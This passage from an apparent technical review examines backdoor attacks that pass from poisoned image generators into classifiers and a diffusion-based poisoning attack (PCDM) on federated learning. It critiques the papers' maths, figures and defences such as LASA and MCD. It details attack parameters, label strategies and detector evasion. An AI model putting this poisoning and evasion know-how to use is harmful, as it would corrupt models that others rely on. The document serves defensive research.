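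The fine-tuning results depend on a stronger trigger at test time. Lu and colleagues raised COMBAT's limit from 10 in the generator's training images to 25 in the test images, and SIG's amplitude from 40 to 50. They call the test triggers slightly stronger, but COMBAT's was two and a half times as strong. For the generators trained from scratch, they used the same strength in training and testing. If they had done the same for fine-tuning, the gap between its 46.5 per cent and the 51.6 per cent from training from scratch would probably be wider.

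### How the mix of real and generated images matters

Suppose a user has r real and s generated images of the target class, and the generator puts the trigger on a share q of its images. The share of the class that carries the trigger is then

q·s/(r + s)

If a training set has equal numbers of real and generated images, and every generated image carries a trigger, the poisoned share is 50 per cent. That share rises as the proportion of generated images increases. People who rely heavily on synthetic data should therefore face a greater risk. Lu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often when they halved the poisoned share, which supports this. However, none of their experiments changes only the mix of real and generated images, and other choices can outweigh its effect.

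In their test of zero-shot learning, for example, the user has no real training images for the task, so every picture of the target class comes from the poisoned generator. The attack's success rate was lower than with the equal mix, reaching at most 60.3 per cent for SIG and 64.5 per cent for U-COMBAT. This is probably because the classifiers used CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, to extract features, and training changed only a final layer. That layer can respond to the stripes only to the extent that CLIP's features already capture them, whereas a network trained from scratch can learn new features for them. Freezing a trusted pretrained network may therefore give some protection, but not nearly enough to rely on.

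Another test, again with a frozen feature extractor, combined 5 real images with 800 generated ones per class, making each class 99.4 per cent synthetic. Adding the generated images raised clean accuracy by more than ten points over the real images alone, and the attack still worked. Users with very little data gain the most from a generator, but they also have few real images to dilute the trigger.

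### TEMPO-Diffusion and its time window

TEMPO-Diffusion, the June 2026 attack by Aiken and colleagues, uses both kinds of trigger. The generator inpaints, filling in a missing area of a picture with an object of the requested class. A small noise trigger is meant to activate the backdoor in the generator, which then draws an image trigger, a magenta square, into its output. The backdoor affects only one class.

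The noise trigger is present only during a window of timesteps. In the version used to train classifiers, the window runs from step 750 to step 250, counting down from pure noise at step 1,000. An on-off rule adds the trigger to poisoned training examples only inside this window. From these examples, the network learns to reconstruct the attacker's picture before and during the window and a normal picture after it.

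The attack produced far more marked images when the window opened at step 1,000 or 750 than when it opened at step 500, where it mostly failed. Aiken and colleagues conclude that the last part of denoising has too little influence on the picture.

The attacker does not need to control the victim's starting noise, because the backdoor can fire without its noise trigger. With the standard sampler and ordinary noise, between 2.7 and 28.5 per cent of images of the requested class were poisoned, depending on the data set and the version of the attack. For other classes, the rate never exceeded 0.3 per cent. The backdoor also fired on ordinary noise with four faster samplers described in the appendix.

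Adding the noise trigger made little difference with the standard sampler. In eight of nine settings, it raised the share of poisoned images by less than six percentage points. This may be because the sampler adds fresh noise at each step. On the linear schedule, the fraction of the starting noise left at step 750 is √(ᾱ_1000/ᾱ_750), or about 11 per cent, so a trigger in the starting noise has almost disappeared before the window opens. DDIM, which can run without fresh noise, preserves the trigger much better. With DDIM, 29.7 to 98.4 per cent of the requested images were poisoned when the trigger was present, and 3.9 to 21.9 per cent when it was absent.

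Chance matches are far too rare to explain why the backdoor activates so often on ordinary noise, even though the noise trigger is only 4 by 4 pixels. The training procedure suggests a better explanation. Between steps 1,000 and 750, the network learns to produce the attacker's picture from noise that does not yet contain the trigger. At those steps, the poisoned examples act like ordinary poisoned images, and the network learns that pictures of the requested class sometimes have a magenta square.

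This cannot be the full explanation, because a window that opens at step 500 leaves an even longer stretch without the trigger but produced few marked images. Perhaps the 500 steps that follow are enough for the network to return to a normal picture when the trigger is absent.

The share of poisoned images also depends on the size of the noise trigger. On a set of German traffic signs, about 15 per cent of the images generated from ordinary noise were poisoned with a 4-by-4 trigger, but about 1 per cent with an 8-by-8 trigger. A larger patch gives the network more evidence of whether the trigger is present, so it may learn more easily to produce clean images when the trigger is absent.

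If the backdoor is meant to work on ordinary noise, it is unclear what the noise trigger adds. Aiken and colleagues use the window to control how many images are poisoned, but an attacker could also control this by choosing how many training images to mark. Their results for downstream classifiers do not include a generator trained on ordinary poisoned images, a comparison that would show whether the trigger adds anything.

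### What the labels teach the classifier

The user labels each generated image with the class they requested. Aiken and colleagues tried three arrangements, which differ in what appears next to the magenta square. Suppose the affected request is for a stop sign:

- In the same-class version, the user sometimes receives a stop sign with the square. The label is correct, as in the Data-Chain Backdoor.
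- In the one-to-one version, the user sometimes receives another particular sign, such as a yield sign, with the square. The label still says "stop".
- In the all-to-one version, the user sometimes receives any sign with the square, and the label again says "stop".

They trained ResNet-50 classifiers entirely on generated images. Besides CIFAR-10, they used GTSRB, the German traffic-sign set, and CALISA, their own collection of 40 types of Canadian and American signs. The CIFAR-10 classifiers had 5,000 images per class and the traffic-sign classifiers had 1,000. The first figure in each pair below is for the standard sampler and the second is for DDIM, both with ordinary starting noise:

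| Data and version | Requested class poisoned | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean generator | None | 84.1 / 85.5% | 11.6 / 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | 28.5 / 18.0% | 82.7 / 84.7% | 90.6 / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, same-class | 8.8 / 10.2% | 83.1 / 82.3% | 96.5 / 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 15.0 / 11.7% | 82.8 / 80.8% | 95.0 / 69.4% |
| GTSRB, clean generator | None | 98.2 / 98.8% | 3.9 / 2.7% |
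| GTSRB, one-to-one | 22.3 / 21.9% | 97.8 / 96.7% | 80.3 / 98.5% |
| GTSRB, same-class | 11.5 / 10.9% | 98.3 / 97.3% | 28.4 / 17.6% |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 6.2 / 7.8% | 97.6 / 96.6% | 98.5 / 79.0% |
| CALISA, clean generator | None | 98.2 / 97.7% | 2.5 / 0.7% |
| CALISA, one-to-one | 2.7 / 3.9% | 97.5 / 97.9% | 100.0 / 53.8% |
| CALISA, same-class | 11.7 / 13.3% | 97.3 / 97.6% | 64.4 / 28.6% |
| CALISA, all-to-one | 18.4 / 14.8% | 97.5 / 97.7% | 86.9 / 96.5% |

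Every classifier trained on poisoned output was more vulnerable to the square than one trained on clean output. Clean accuracy fell by at most 4.7 percentage points, and by at most 2.2 on traffic signs. Aiken and colleagues also mention a fall of about 12 per cent on CIFAR-10, which probably refers to a comparison with real photographs.

The one-to-one attack did not achieve its aim, which was to affect marked signs of one type and leave other marked signs alone. The classifiers tended to give the attacker's chosen label whenever the square was present. Aiken and colleagues also say that the attack should make the classifier mistake a marked stop sign for the other type, but the poisoned images show the other type and are labelled "stop", which trains the classifier to make the opposite mistake. In either direction, the high success rates for this version do not show that an attacker can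 choose which signs the backdoor affects.

Wrong labels made the traffic-sign attacks much more effective. On GTSRB with the standard sampler, the all-to-one version poisoned about 62 of 1,000 images in the requested class (6.2 per cent) and succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time. The same-class version poisoned more images, about 115, but succeeded only 28.4 per cent of the time. On CALISA, the one-to-one version succeeded every time with about 27 poisoned images in a training set of 40,000.

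A classifier's training loss explains much of this. For an image with label y, standard training raises the score of y by an amount proportional to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier already gives that label. If p_y is 0.98 for a marked stop sign, the factor is only 0.02, so the classifier learns almost nothing about the square from that image. If a marked yield sign is labelled "stop", p_y may be 0.01, which makes the factor 0.99, and the square is the only clue that fits the label. CIFAR-10 is harder to classify than traffic signs, which may be why the same-class version did so well there with the standard sampler.

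The number of poisoned images predicts the attack's success poorly, even within one version of the attack. For CIFAR-10 in the same-class version, DDIM produced slightly more images with the square than the standard sampler did, but its success rate was only about half as high. For GTSRB in the one-to-one version, the two samplers produced almost the same share of poisoned images, but DDIM's success rate was 18 percentage points higher. Differences in image quality or chance variation between training runs could explain these results.

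*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) gives more evidence that triggers in correctly labelled images can be hard to learn. In its attack, InvLBA, the attacker supplies the finished images. The tests used small data sets with four generated images for every real one, and the researchers poisoned a fifth of the target class. Older triggers often worked less well on generated images than on photographs, even though they were added after generation, so the generator could not erase them. On average over six data sets, COMBAT's success rate fell from 22.7 to 7.9 per cent, and Narcissus's from 25.3 to 18.4 per cent.

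The paper's explanation is that a clean classifier still recognises generated images after the attacker has added the trigger, so a classifier in training has less need to rely on the trigger. To test this, the researchers measured a clean classifier's average confidence in the correct class. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.33 for photographs with the trigger and 0.45 for generated images with the trigger, which fits the explanation. On a set of cat and dog breeds, the difference was negligible (0.29 and 0.30), yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.1 to 4.4 per cent, so confidence accounts for only part of the problem.

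With InvLBA, the attacker instead puts the trigger into the image's compressed code and optimises it so that a substitute classifier assigns the resulting image to the target class. The attack succeeded 71.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 39.9 per cent on a set with 196 types of car to 98.3 per cent on a small subset of CIFAR-10. Against three other types of classifier, it succeeded between 50 and 98 per cent of the time. Subtle triggers can therefore survive in synthetic data if the attacker designs them for the generator.

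The InvLBA results do not show that a downloaded generator would produce such triggers by itself, because the generator does not have to learn the pattern from training data. To add the same trigger to a test picture, the attacker would also apparently have to process the picture with Stable Diffusion, so a sticker on a real object would not work. The Data-Chain Backdoor appeared two months before InvLBA and used several faint triggers with correct labels. The InvLBA paper overlooks it in claiming that no earlier method had made an invisible clean-label attack on generative augmentation.

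### How far the results reach

The evidence is strongest for visible or fairly simple patterns in small classification tasks. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, the CALISA images 128, and Lu and colleagues' ImageNet images 256. Their classifiers distinguished ten classes, and the traffic-sign sets have about forty. InvLBA was weakest on the set with the most classes. This only hints that larger tasks might be safer, because that set was also difficult in other ways.

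The experiments also used old generators, namely small models trained from scratch and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022. Newer flow models learn by a different method and often use encoders that preserve more detail. Those encoders could carry fine triggers more faithfully, so the results from older generators do not necessarily overstate the risk. We found no published test of whether classifiers inherit a backdoor from a current large generator.

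TEMPO-Diffusion's trigger is particularly easy to see. If the magenta square is 8 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, it covers a sixteenth of the picture. A user who looked through a few hundred generated stop signs would probably notice the squares, and in the two versions with wrong labels they would also find signs of the wrong type. Aiken and colleagues chose the square so that software could easily count the poisoned images, and they say a real attacker could use something subtler. The results for Narcissus and COMBAT suggest that a subtler mark would also be harder for the generator to reproduce.

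A real attacker also has to get the trigger into the finished classifier's input. A coloured square could be a sticker on a road sign, although Aiken and colleagues tested their classifiers on images, not on physical signs. SIG covers the whole picture with stripes, so the attacker would need to edit the image before the classifier receives it. That is realistic for a service where people upload pictures, but much less realistic for a camera in a car.

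Within these limits, inheritance is well established. Separate research groups found it with several triggers and data sets, and two common defences applied to the finished classifiers did not remove or detect Lu and colleagues' backdoor. A careful user would worry most about a downloaded generator that produces correctly labelled images with a faint trigger. The best results so far for this case on Stable Diffusion are 63.7 per cent with stripes and 46.5 per cent with a fine pattern that was two and a half times as strong in the test as in training.

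## Can a stretched noise schedule and a noise vector spoil federated training?

A malicious client in federated training can use a diffusion model for poisoning without hiding a backdoor in it. The client runs the generator itself, trains on the output, and sends the server only a model update. Sun and colleagues described such an attack, called PCDM (Poisoning-Oriented Conditional Diffusion Model), in May 2026. It is untargeted, meaning that it aims to lower the global model's overall accuracy.

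Before federated training begins, each malicious client trains a small diffusion model on its own images. It uses this model to generate vague, noisy pictures, gives them labels copied from the real images, and from then on trains on them instead of the real ones. It otherwise follows the rules. Malicious clients do not need to cooperate or know anything about other clients' data.

PCDM builds on earlier work by the same group. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presented VagueGAN, which makes vague images with a GAN, and a defence that detects it. VagueGAN's images are so similar that they leave a trace in the client's updates. The group expected a diffusion model to produce more varied images and so avoid the trace. For PCDM, they enlarged the noise steps of the ordinary diffusion method and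 added a random vector to the network's input.

### Larger noise steps

PCDM multiplies each value in the noise schedule by a factor e_t and uses fewer steps to compensate:

β̂_t = e_t·β_t, with T̂ = T/ē

Here ē is the average factor. If it is 50, the usual 1,000 steps become 20, the number that Sun and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Training the model and generating 3,000 CIFAR-10 images took 211 seconds, compared with 1,445 for an ordinary diffusion model. They measured both times on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, although the intended clients are devices such as smart cameras.

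The paper's explanation of how many steps are enough contains an error. It gives ᾱ_T as about e^−5 for the ordinary schedule, but the calculation includes a square root, so e^−5 (about 0.7 per cent) is √ᾱ_T, the share of the picture's amplitude that remains. The paper then applies the same target to ᾱ_T itself. With β = 0.1, each step multiplies ᾱ by 0.9, and 48 steps bring it down to about e^−5. Taking the square root shows that this example leaves about 8 per cent of the picture's amplitude, compared with 0.6 per cent for the standard schedule.

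A remnant of 8 per cent is slightly larger than the one in Stable Diffusion's schedule, and that remnant was enough to give its pictures the wrong brightness. Matching the standard schedule's remnant would take about 96 steps at β = 0.1. The 48-step example also breaks the paper's separate rule that the β values must have the same sum as in the standard schedule, which would take about 100 steps.

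In the 20-step version, multiplying the whole standard schedule by 50 would raise its last β value from 0.02 to 1. A step with β = 1 erases the picture completely, and the sampler would have to divide by √(1−β), which is zero. So the factors must vary from step to step or depart from the equal-sum rule, but Sun and colleagues do not list the ones they used.

Large steps also make denoising less accurate. An ordinary sampler draws each less noisy image from a Gaussian distribution. Bayes' rule gives the distribution it should draw from:

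p(x_{t−1} | x_t) ∝ p(x_t | x_{t−1})·p(x_{t−1})

The first factor is a Gaussian in x_{t−1} with a standard deviation of √(β_t/(1−β_t)). When β_t is small, this Gaussian is so narrow that the second factor hardly curves across it, and the product is still close to a Gaussian. When β_t is large, the first factor can span several separate kinds of image, and the product can have a peak for each.

Suppose a pixel is black (−1) in half of the training images and white (1) in the other half, and its noisy value is 0 at a step where ᾱ_t = 0.54. If β_t = 0.01, the possible earlier values form two Gaussians centred at −0.016 and 0.016, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1. They overlap so much that one Gaussian describes them well. If β_t = 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.29 and the centres are at −0.83 and 0.83, with few values between them. The sampler still draws from one Gaussian centred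 at 0, so it tends to produce a grey pixel where the training images have only black or white. Later steps can correct such errors, but a short schedule has few later steps.

Sun and colleagues write that large strides leave the harmful features of the data in place because the network cannot denoise accurately, which is the effect they want. The Gaussian approximation depends on the size of each step, so keeping the sum of the β values equal does not make the denoising smooth and easy to learn, although they argue elsewhere that it does. DDIM can skip most steps of a normally trained model and still generate clean images rather than vague ones, so a short sampling schedule does not prove that a client is malicious.

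### The noise vector

The second change is a vector v of Gaussian noise, whose mean and spread the attacker chooses. A function r reshapes it to fit the image. In the training loss, the client adds it to the picture before the noise:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t·(x_0 + r(v)) + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε, t)‖²

During generation, the sampler adds r(v) to the running picture again at every step.

Sun and colleagues claim that the vector v leaves the noising process unchanged, and that the process therefore preserves the structure of the real data. This does not fit their loss, which adds noise to x_0 + r(v) instead of x_0. Their proof assumes that each noising step does not depend on v, which is what it is supposed to prove. The claim would be true if the network received v as a separate conditioning input alongside an ordinary noisy image.

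They then split the score as one would for a class label, with v in place of the label, and call the guidance term, ∇ log p(v | x_t), the "adversarial gradient". With a class label, this term is useful because a noisy picture of a bird contains some evidence for the label "bird". But v is random and unrelated to the picture. If the noising process also ignores v, then x_t contains no evidence about it, and p(v | x_t) equals p(v). Since p(v) does not depend on x_t, the adversarial gradient is zero, and the claims together imply that v has no effect.

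The published loss does give the vector an effect. For one known image, it changes the score by

√ᾱ_t·r(v)/(1−ᾱ_t)

This term pushes the generated picture towards the original plus the vector. It does not include the classifier or its errors, so "adversarial" describes the attacker's intention more than the mathematics. The images could still harm a classifier because they are shifted and noisy.

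The sampler creates another mismatch between training and generation. At the noisiest training steps, the network's input contains almost none of the vector or the picture, but during generation the sampler adds the vector at full strength at those same steps. The network has not learned to handle such inputs, which probably makes its output worse.

The paper's last theoretical result is a Taylor expansion of the generated image in powers of v. Any smooth generator has such an expansion, whether or not it is harmful. The paper's version also omits the random part of the linear term, which is the largest source of variation when the vector's spread is small. The evidence that the attack works therefore comes from the experiments.

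### How much accuracy the global model lost

Sun and colleagues simulated 100 clients over 200 rounds. In each round the server picked 20 clients at random, and each made five passes over its local data. The training sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 50,000 images each, or 500 per client. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so a malicious client had on average five images of each class to train its diffusion model on.

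These are the global model's accuracies when 30 of the 100 clients were malicious. In the "even" rows, the clients had random shares of the data, and in the "uneven" rows, some classes were much more common on some clients than on others.

| Data | No attack | Heavy noise added to real images | VagueGAN | PCDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, even | 88.0% | 85.6% | 84.8% | 84.2% |
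| CIFAR-10, even | 76.3% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100, even | 55.7% | 48.6% | 39.4% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, uneven | 98.4% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, uneven | 87.3% | 85.3% | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 73.6% | 69.9% | 67.8% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | 53.4% | 43.0% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

(Fashion-MNIST is a set of small grey pictures of clothing.)

Accuracy fell sharply only on CIFAR-100, by 18.4 points when the data was spread evenly across clients and 16.2 points when it was spread unevenly. On MNIST it fell by at most 1.6 points, even though nearly a third of the clients trained on generated pictures. With 5 per cent of the clients malicious, accuracy fell from 76.3 to 74.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 55.7 to 52.1 per cent on CIFAR-100.

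PCDM did more damage than VagueGAN in 25 of the 32 combinations of data set, distribution and share of malicious clients, less in 5, and the same in 2, though Sun and colleagues describe it as consistently more damaging than its rivals. Four of the five combinations where VagueGAN did more damage were on CIFAR-100, where the attacks did the most harm. On the other three data sets, the two attacks never differed by more than 1.5 points.

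Such small differences are hard to trust because the results for the six rival attacks, 192 figures in all, are identical after rounding to those in the 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues, which describes a different set-up. The accuracies without an attack also match. The 2024 paper describes a system with 60 clients, of which the server picked 10 per round. The PCDM paper describes 100 clients and 20 per round, and says that all methods used the same division of the data and the same random seeds. Two different systems would not produce the same 192 results by chance, so either the newer paper reused the old figures or one of the papers misdescribes its set-up.

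If the figures came from the older system, PCDM and its rivals were not tested under the same conditions. A client in a 60-client system has about 833 CIFAR images instead of 500, and that alone could change accuracy by a point or two. The no-attack baseline would also come from the older system, so the accuracy loss attributed to PCDM would be uncertain by a similar amount. The large effect on CIFAR-100 would probably remain in a fair comparison, but PCDM's 0.2-point lead over VagueGAN on CIFAR-10 might disappear.

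The comparison with label flipping is also uneven. In the 2024 version, a malicious client on a ten-class data set relabels all the images of one class as another, such as 6s as 0s. This changes about a tenth of its labels, whereas PCDM and VagueGAN replace every image. Label flipping still reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 72.9 per cent with evenly spread data, only 1.2 points above the result for PCDM.

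### Aggregation rules that discard suspicious updates

The results so far are for plain federated averaging. Much of the research on robust aggregation concerns "Byzantine" clients, which may send the server anything, including updates calculated to cause the most harm. PCDM's clients are more limited because they follow the normal training procedure, but on bad data.

The simplest rules treat each model parameter separately. A trimmed mean, for example, discards the highest and lowest values that clients send for a parameter and averages the rest. Sun and colleagues tested three rules that are more elaborate than these.

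Multi-Krum favours updates that are close to others. If Δ_i is client i's update, the server calculates

s_i = Σ_j ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖²

over client i's neighbours, and prefers the updates with the lowest totals. An isolated update has a high total. Sun and colleagues describe the rule as keeping a subset of the updates, but Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, describe it as choosing a single one. The difference matters because a server that keeps one update per round learns from only one client's images at a time.

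*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes SignGuard, which combines two filters. The first compares the length of each client's update with the median length and removes those that are far too long or short. The second measures the shares of positive, negative and zero values in each update, groups clients with similar shares, and keeps the largest group. The server averages only the updates that pass both filters.

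Checking the signs of the values in clients' updates helps against the Little is Enough attack. In that attack, malicious clients estimate the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of the honest values for each parameter j, then send μ_j − z·σ_j. A small z keeps the update close to the honest ones, but where σ_j is much larger than μ_j, it can turn a positive value negative, which changes the balance of signs across the network. PCDM doesn't calculate its updates this way, so there is less reason to expect an unusual balance.

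Xu, Zhang and Hu designed the third rule, LASA, which works on one layer of the network at a time. The server first sets all but the largest values in each update to zero. For each layer, it then measures the length of what remains and the share of non-zero values that are positive. It turns both measures into scores:

score_i = (x_i − median)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation across clients. A client whose score is too far from zero on either measure is left out of the average for that layer, though its other layers may still count.

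LASA assumes that malicious updates differ clearly from honest ones in length or direction. Its score is also weaker against many attackers, because they inflate the standard deviation that the server divides by. If 14 of 20 clients share one value and 6 malicious clients share another that is a distance d away, the standard deviation is d·√(0.3·0.7), or about 0.46·d. Each malicious client then scores d / (0.46·d), or about 2.2, however large d is. With only 2 malicious clients, each would score 3.3, so a cut-off of 3 would catch them but miss the group of six.

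Sun and colleagues used ResNet-18, a stronger classifier than in their main experiments, and measured the global model's accuracy under PCDM:

| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.25% | 84.73% | 65.99% | 55.26% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.51% | 82.79% | 52.66% | 50.68% |
| SignGuard | 89.90% | 85.32% | 63.64% | 56.83% |
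| LASA | 91.95% | 85.84% | 63.96% | 61.15% |

The results are more mixed than their conclusion that PCDM is a substantial threat to every rule they tested. On CIFAR-100, where the attack was strongest, plain averaging lost 10.7 points of accuracy and LASA lost only 2.8, so LASA prevented most of the damage. On CIFAR-10, LASA lost 6.1 points, more than the 5.5 that plain averaging lost, but it still finished with the highest accuracy.

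Multi-Krum lost the least on both data sets, 0.7 and 2.0 points. But even without an attack, it scored 13.3 points below plain averaging on CIFAR-100 because it discarded useful updates from honest clients. Even with 30 per cent of the clients malicious, a server would have done better with plain averaging. A small loss under attack therefore does not make a rule a good defence if the rule reduces performance in every round without an attack.

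Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. LASA beat plain averaging by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 when there was no attacker, which suggests that results vary by that much between runs or that the implementations differ. The random choice of clients also adds variation. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 each round, at least half of those picked will be malicious in about 3 per cent of rounds, or six rounds out of 200. SignGuard's guarantee requires an honest majority, so it does not cover those rounds.

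Sun and colleagues repeated the test on 66,113 images of seven vehicle types from VRAI, a collection of aerial photographs of vehicles. They report that accuracy fell under all four rules as the share of malicious clients rose from 10 to 30 per cent. This test can show only whether the attack works on another kind of image, although they present VRAI as evidence that it works in real wireless networks.

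### Tracking a client over many rounds

The aggregation rules compare clients within a round, while Model Consistency-Based Defense (MCD) compares each client's models over many rounds (80 in the experiments). Sun and colleagues published MCD with VagueGAN in 2024.

VagueGAN trains two networks against each other. A generator G makes images from random noise z, and a discriminator D estimates whether an image is real. The loss multiplies the discriminator's output by 1+κ, where κ is between 0 and 1:

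min_G max_D E[log((1+κ)·D(x))] + E[log(1 − (1+κ)·D(G(z)))]

The 2024 paper derives from this that the density of generated images is (1−κ)/(1+κ) times that of real ones. That cannot be right, because both densities must integrate to 1. Substituting D′ for (1+κ)·D turns the formula into the ordinary GAN loss, so the factor does not change what an ideal generator learns as long as D′ stays below 1. The factor may still disrupt training in practice, and the experiments showed more damage with a larger κ. The attack also stops the GAN's training early, which would produce vague images by itself.

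MCD relies on these images being similar to each other. The server uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the models vary most, to reduce every model a client uploads to a point in two dimensions. It then calculates the centre c_i of each client's points and their average distance from that centre, d_i, which the paper calls the footprint. A client that trains on repetitive images tends to produce nearly the same model each time, so its footprint is small.

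The server needs a trusted client for comparison, and can act as one by training on data of its own. It calculates baseline values from this client and others like it, and gives each client an abnormality score:

h_i = λ_1·‖c_i − c_base‖/d_base + λ_2·|d_base − d_i|

The weights λ_1 and λ_2 balance the two parts. The server removes any client whose score exceeds the median by a chosen factor.

In an example with 20 clients, the four that used VagueGAN had normal centres but footprints between 0.9 and 1.4, compared with 3.3 to 8.3 for the honest clients. Some of the listed scores do not follow from the formula. With the published weights, an honest client with a footprint of 8.33 against a baseline of 5.55 should score about 6, but the paper lists 0.43. The scoring seems to have penalised only footprints that were too small. Under the formula as printed, the malicious clients would still score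 highest, between 8.7 and 9.7, but by a smaller margin.

When six of the 20 clients used VagueGAN, MCD found an average of 5.8 of them over ten runs. A method that only looked for outliers after PCA found 0.9. But according to the 2024 paper, MCD might fail if an attacker varied the generator's settings, because the models would then be less consistent.

PCDM is the group's attempt at such an attack. A diffusion model can produce more varied pictures than a GAN, so training on its pictures should scatter the client's models more widely. Sun and colleagues plotted the reduced models and found that PCDM's updates overlapped with the honest ones in both position and spread. They report that MCD did not detect the attack effectively.

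MCD also requires the server to know which client sent each update. In the 100-client system, a server that picks 20 clients each round would collect about 16 models from each client in 80 rounds. A system that keeps updates anonymous for privacy, as Xu and colleagues assume for SignGuard, could not use MCD.

### Is PCDM undetectable?

Sun and colleagues tested PCDM against seven detection methods besides MCD. Four of them (PCA, UMAP, K-Means and FedDMC) reduce the updates to a few dimensions and look for outliers or separate clusters. CONTRA compares the directions of updates, and DnC removes those that lie furthest along the main direction of variation. LoMar estimates how closely an update's distribution matches those of its neighbours.

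The paper sums up each method's performance in a composite score:

score = 100·(0.6·recall + 0.4·(1 − false positive rate))

Recall is the share of malicious clients that the method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags. A detector that flags everyone has a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 1, so it scores 60. One that flags no one scores 40, and one that flags clients at random scores somewhere in between. A detector that scores 55 might therefore be flagging clients at random, yet it would look better than one that flags no one. Recall minus the false positive rate would be zero in all three cases.

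The same chart also gives the raw numbers of correct and mistaken flags, which are a better guide. Even if those numbers show that all eight methods failed, that would not establish Sun and colleagues' conclusion that PCDM's updates are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. Several of the methods reduce an update to two dimensions, which discards most of its information, so two groups of models can overlap in the plot and still differ clearly in a direction it leaves out. The LASA rule also prevented most of the damage on CIFAR-100, which suggests that at least some of PCDM's updates differed from honest ones.

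They treat an attack as well hidden if the malicious and honest models are less than about 15 units apart after PCA. The group's 2024 paper set the limit at a stealth score of 0.05, which corresponds to a distance of 20. But the units depend on the network, the data and the other models in the plot, so no fixed distance can separate detectable attacks from undetectable ones.

None of the eight detectors or three aggregation rules tests each client's model on real images. Xu and colleagues mention several earlier defences that do something similar, including one that rejects updates that raise the error rate on the server's labelled data. They point out that a server often has no suitable data and that the checks need extra computation. In the PCDM experiments, though, the server already has a test set and uses it to measure the global model in every round.

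A model trained for five passes on vague pictures should usually do worse on real ones than a model trained on photographs. The server could compare the 20 clients selected in each round and track those that repeatedly lowered accuracy. It should keep the images for this check separate from the final test set, because reusing them would inflate its accuracy figures. The check would be less reliable when data is spread unevenly across clients, because an honest client with pictures of only a few classes may also score badly on the rest. PCDM might still go undetected, but the claim that it is undetectable is weak without such a test.

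### What would idle clients or ordinary synthetic data have cost?

When a client switches from real images to PCDM's output, the global model stops learning from that client's real data and receives updates from bad data instead. The experiments measure the combined effect. Finding out how much damage the generated images do on their own would require also testing the global model when the same clients contribute nothing.

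A client can return the global model unchanged. If 6 of the 20 selected clients do this, the average update is 70 per cent as large as the honest clients' average. The global model then learns more slowly, but nothing pulls it in the wrong direction. After 200 rounds, the slower learning might do little harm. Missing these clients' images could do more, especially on CIFAR-100, where removing 30 per cent of the data would leave about 350 training images per class instead of 500.

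The 2024 paper comes closest to this comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, VagueGAN reduced accuracy from 87.97 to 84.77 per cent when 30 per cent of the clients were malicious. After MCD removed nearly all of those clients, accuracy was 87.89 per cent. Losing them therefore lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so almost all of VagueGAN's damage came from its bad updates. PCDM probably works in the same way on Fashion-MNIST, where it did similar damage. These results are weak evidence about CIFAR-100, because Fashion-MNIST has only ten classes, with 6,000 training pictures of each.

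Ordinary synthetic data would be another useful comparison. Lee, Gong and Kang (2025) tested something similar in *Deceptive Synthetic Updates*, but with recordings of brain activity instead of images. Their 100 clients trained a model to recognise stages of sleep, with 10 taking part in each round. Some clients replaced their recordings with output from a pretrained forecasting model and kept the original labels. These clients wanted to benefit from the shared model without contributing real data, not to damage it.

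When 30 per cent of the clients did this, accuracy fell by 0.5 per cent with plain federated averaging and by no more than 1.7 per cent with five other training methods. In one test, accuracy with only honest clients had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across five runs, so drops this small could be due to chance. When 70 per cent of the clients did it, accuracy fell by 6.1 to 17.1 per cent. When every client used synthetic recordings, it fell by 36 to 53 points. Honest clients can evidently compensate for a moderate amount of synthetic data. But Lee and colleagues made each synthetic recording from a real one, which is easier than generating new pictures from a few hundred examples.

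Sun and colleagues also tested an ordinary diffusion model. They report that its images had little effect as an attack, and that adding the noise vector to PCDM made PCDM more damaging, especially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This supports their view that PCDM does more harm than normal synthetic data. However, they note that on complex data sets such as CIFAR-100, the ordinary model's images also appeared to reduce accuracy. They attribute this to the small amount of data on each client, which is plausible with five pictures per class.

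That exception affects the attack's most striking result, an 18.4-point loss on CIFAR-100. Part of that loss would have occurred even if the malicious clients had honestly tried to generate good images and failed. Another part may come from losing their real pictures. In a fair test of the same 100-client system, the same 30 clients would train on real data in one run, take no part in the second, return the global model unchanged in the third, use an ordinary diffusion model in the fourth, and use PCDM in the fifth. The difference between the last two runs would measure the effect of the larger noise steps and the vector.

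## What if a server or partner shares a poisoned generator?

A malicious client can send bad updates, but the server decides how much weight to give them. A generator that the server uses, or that a partner supplies in place of data, does not get the same scrutiny. If that generator is poisoned, every participant receives the same flaw, so comparing participants will not reveal it.

### A backdoor that every client starts with

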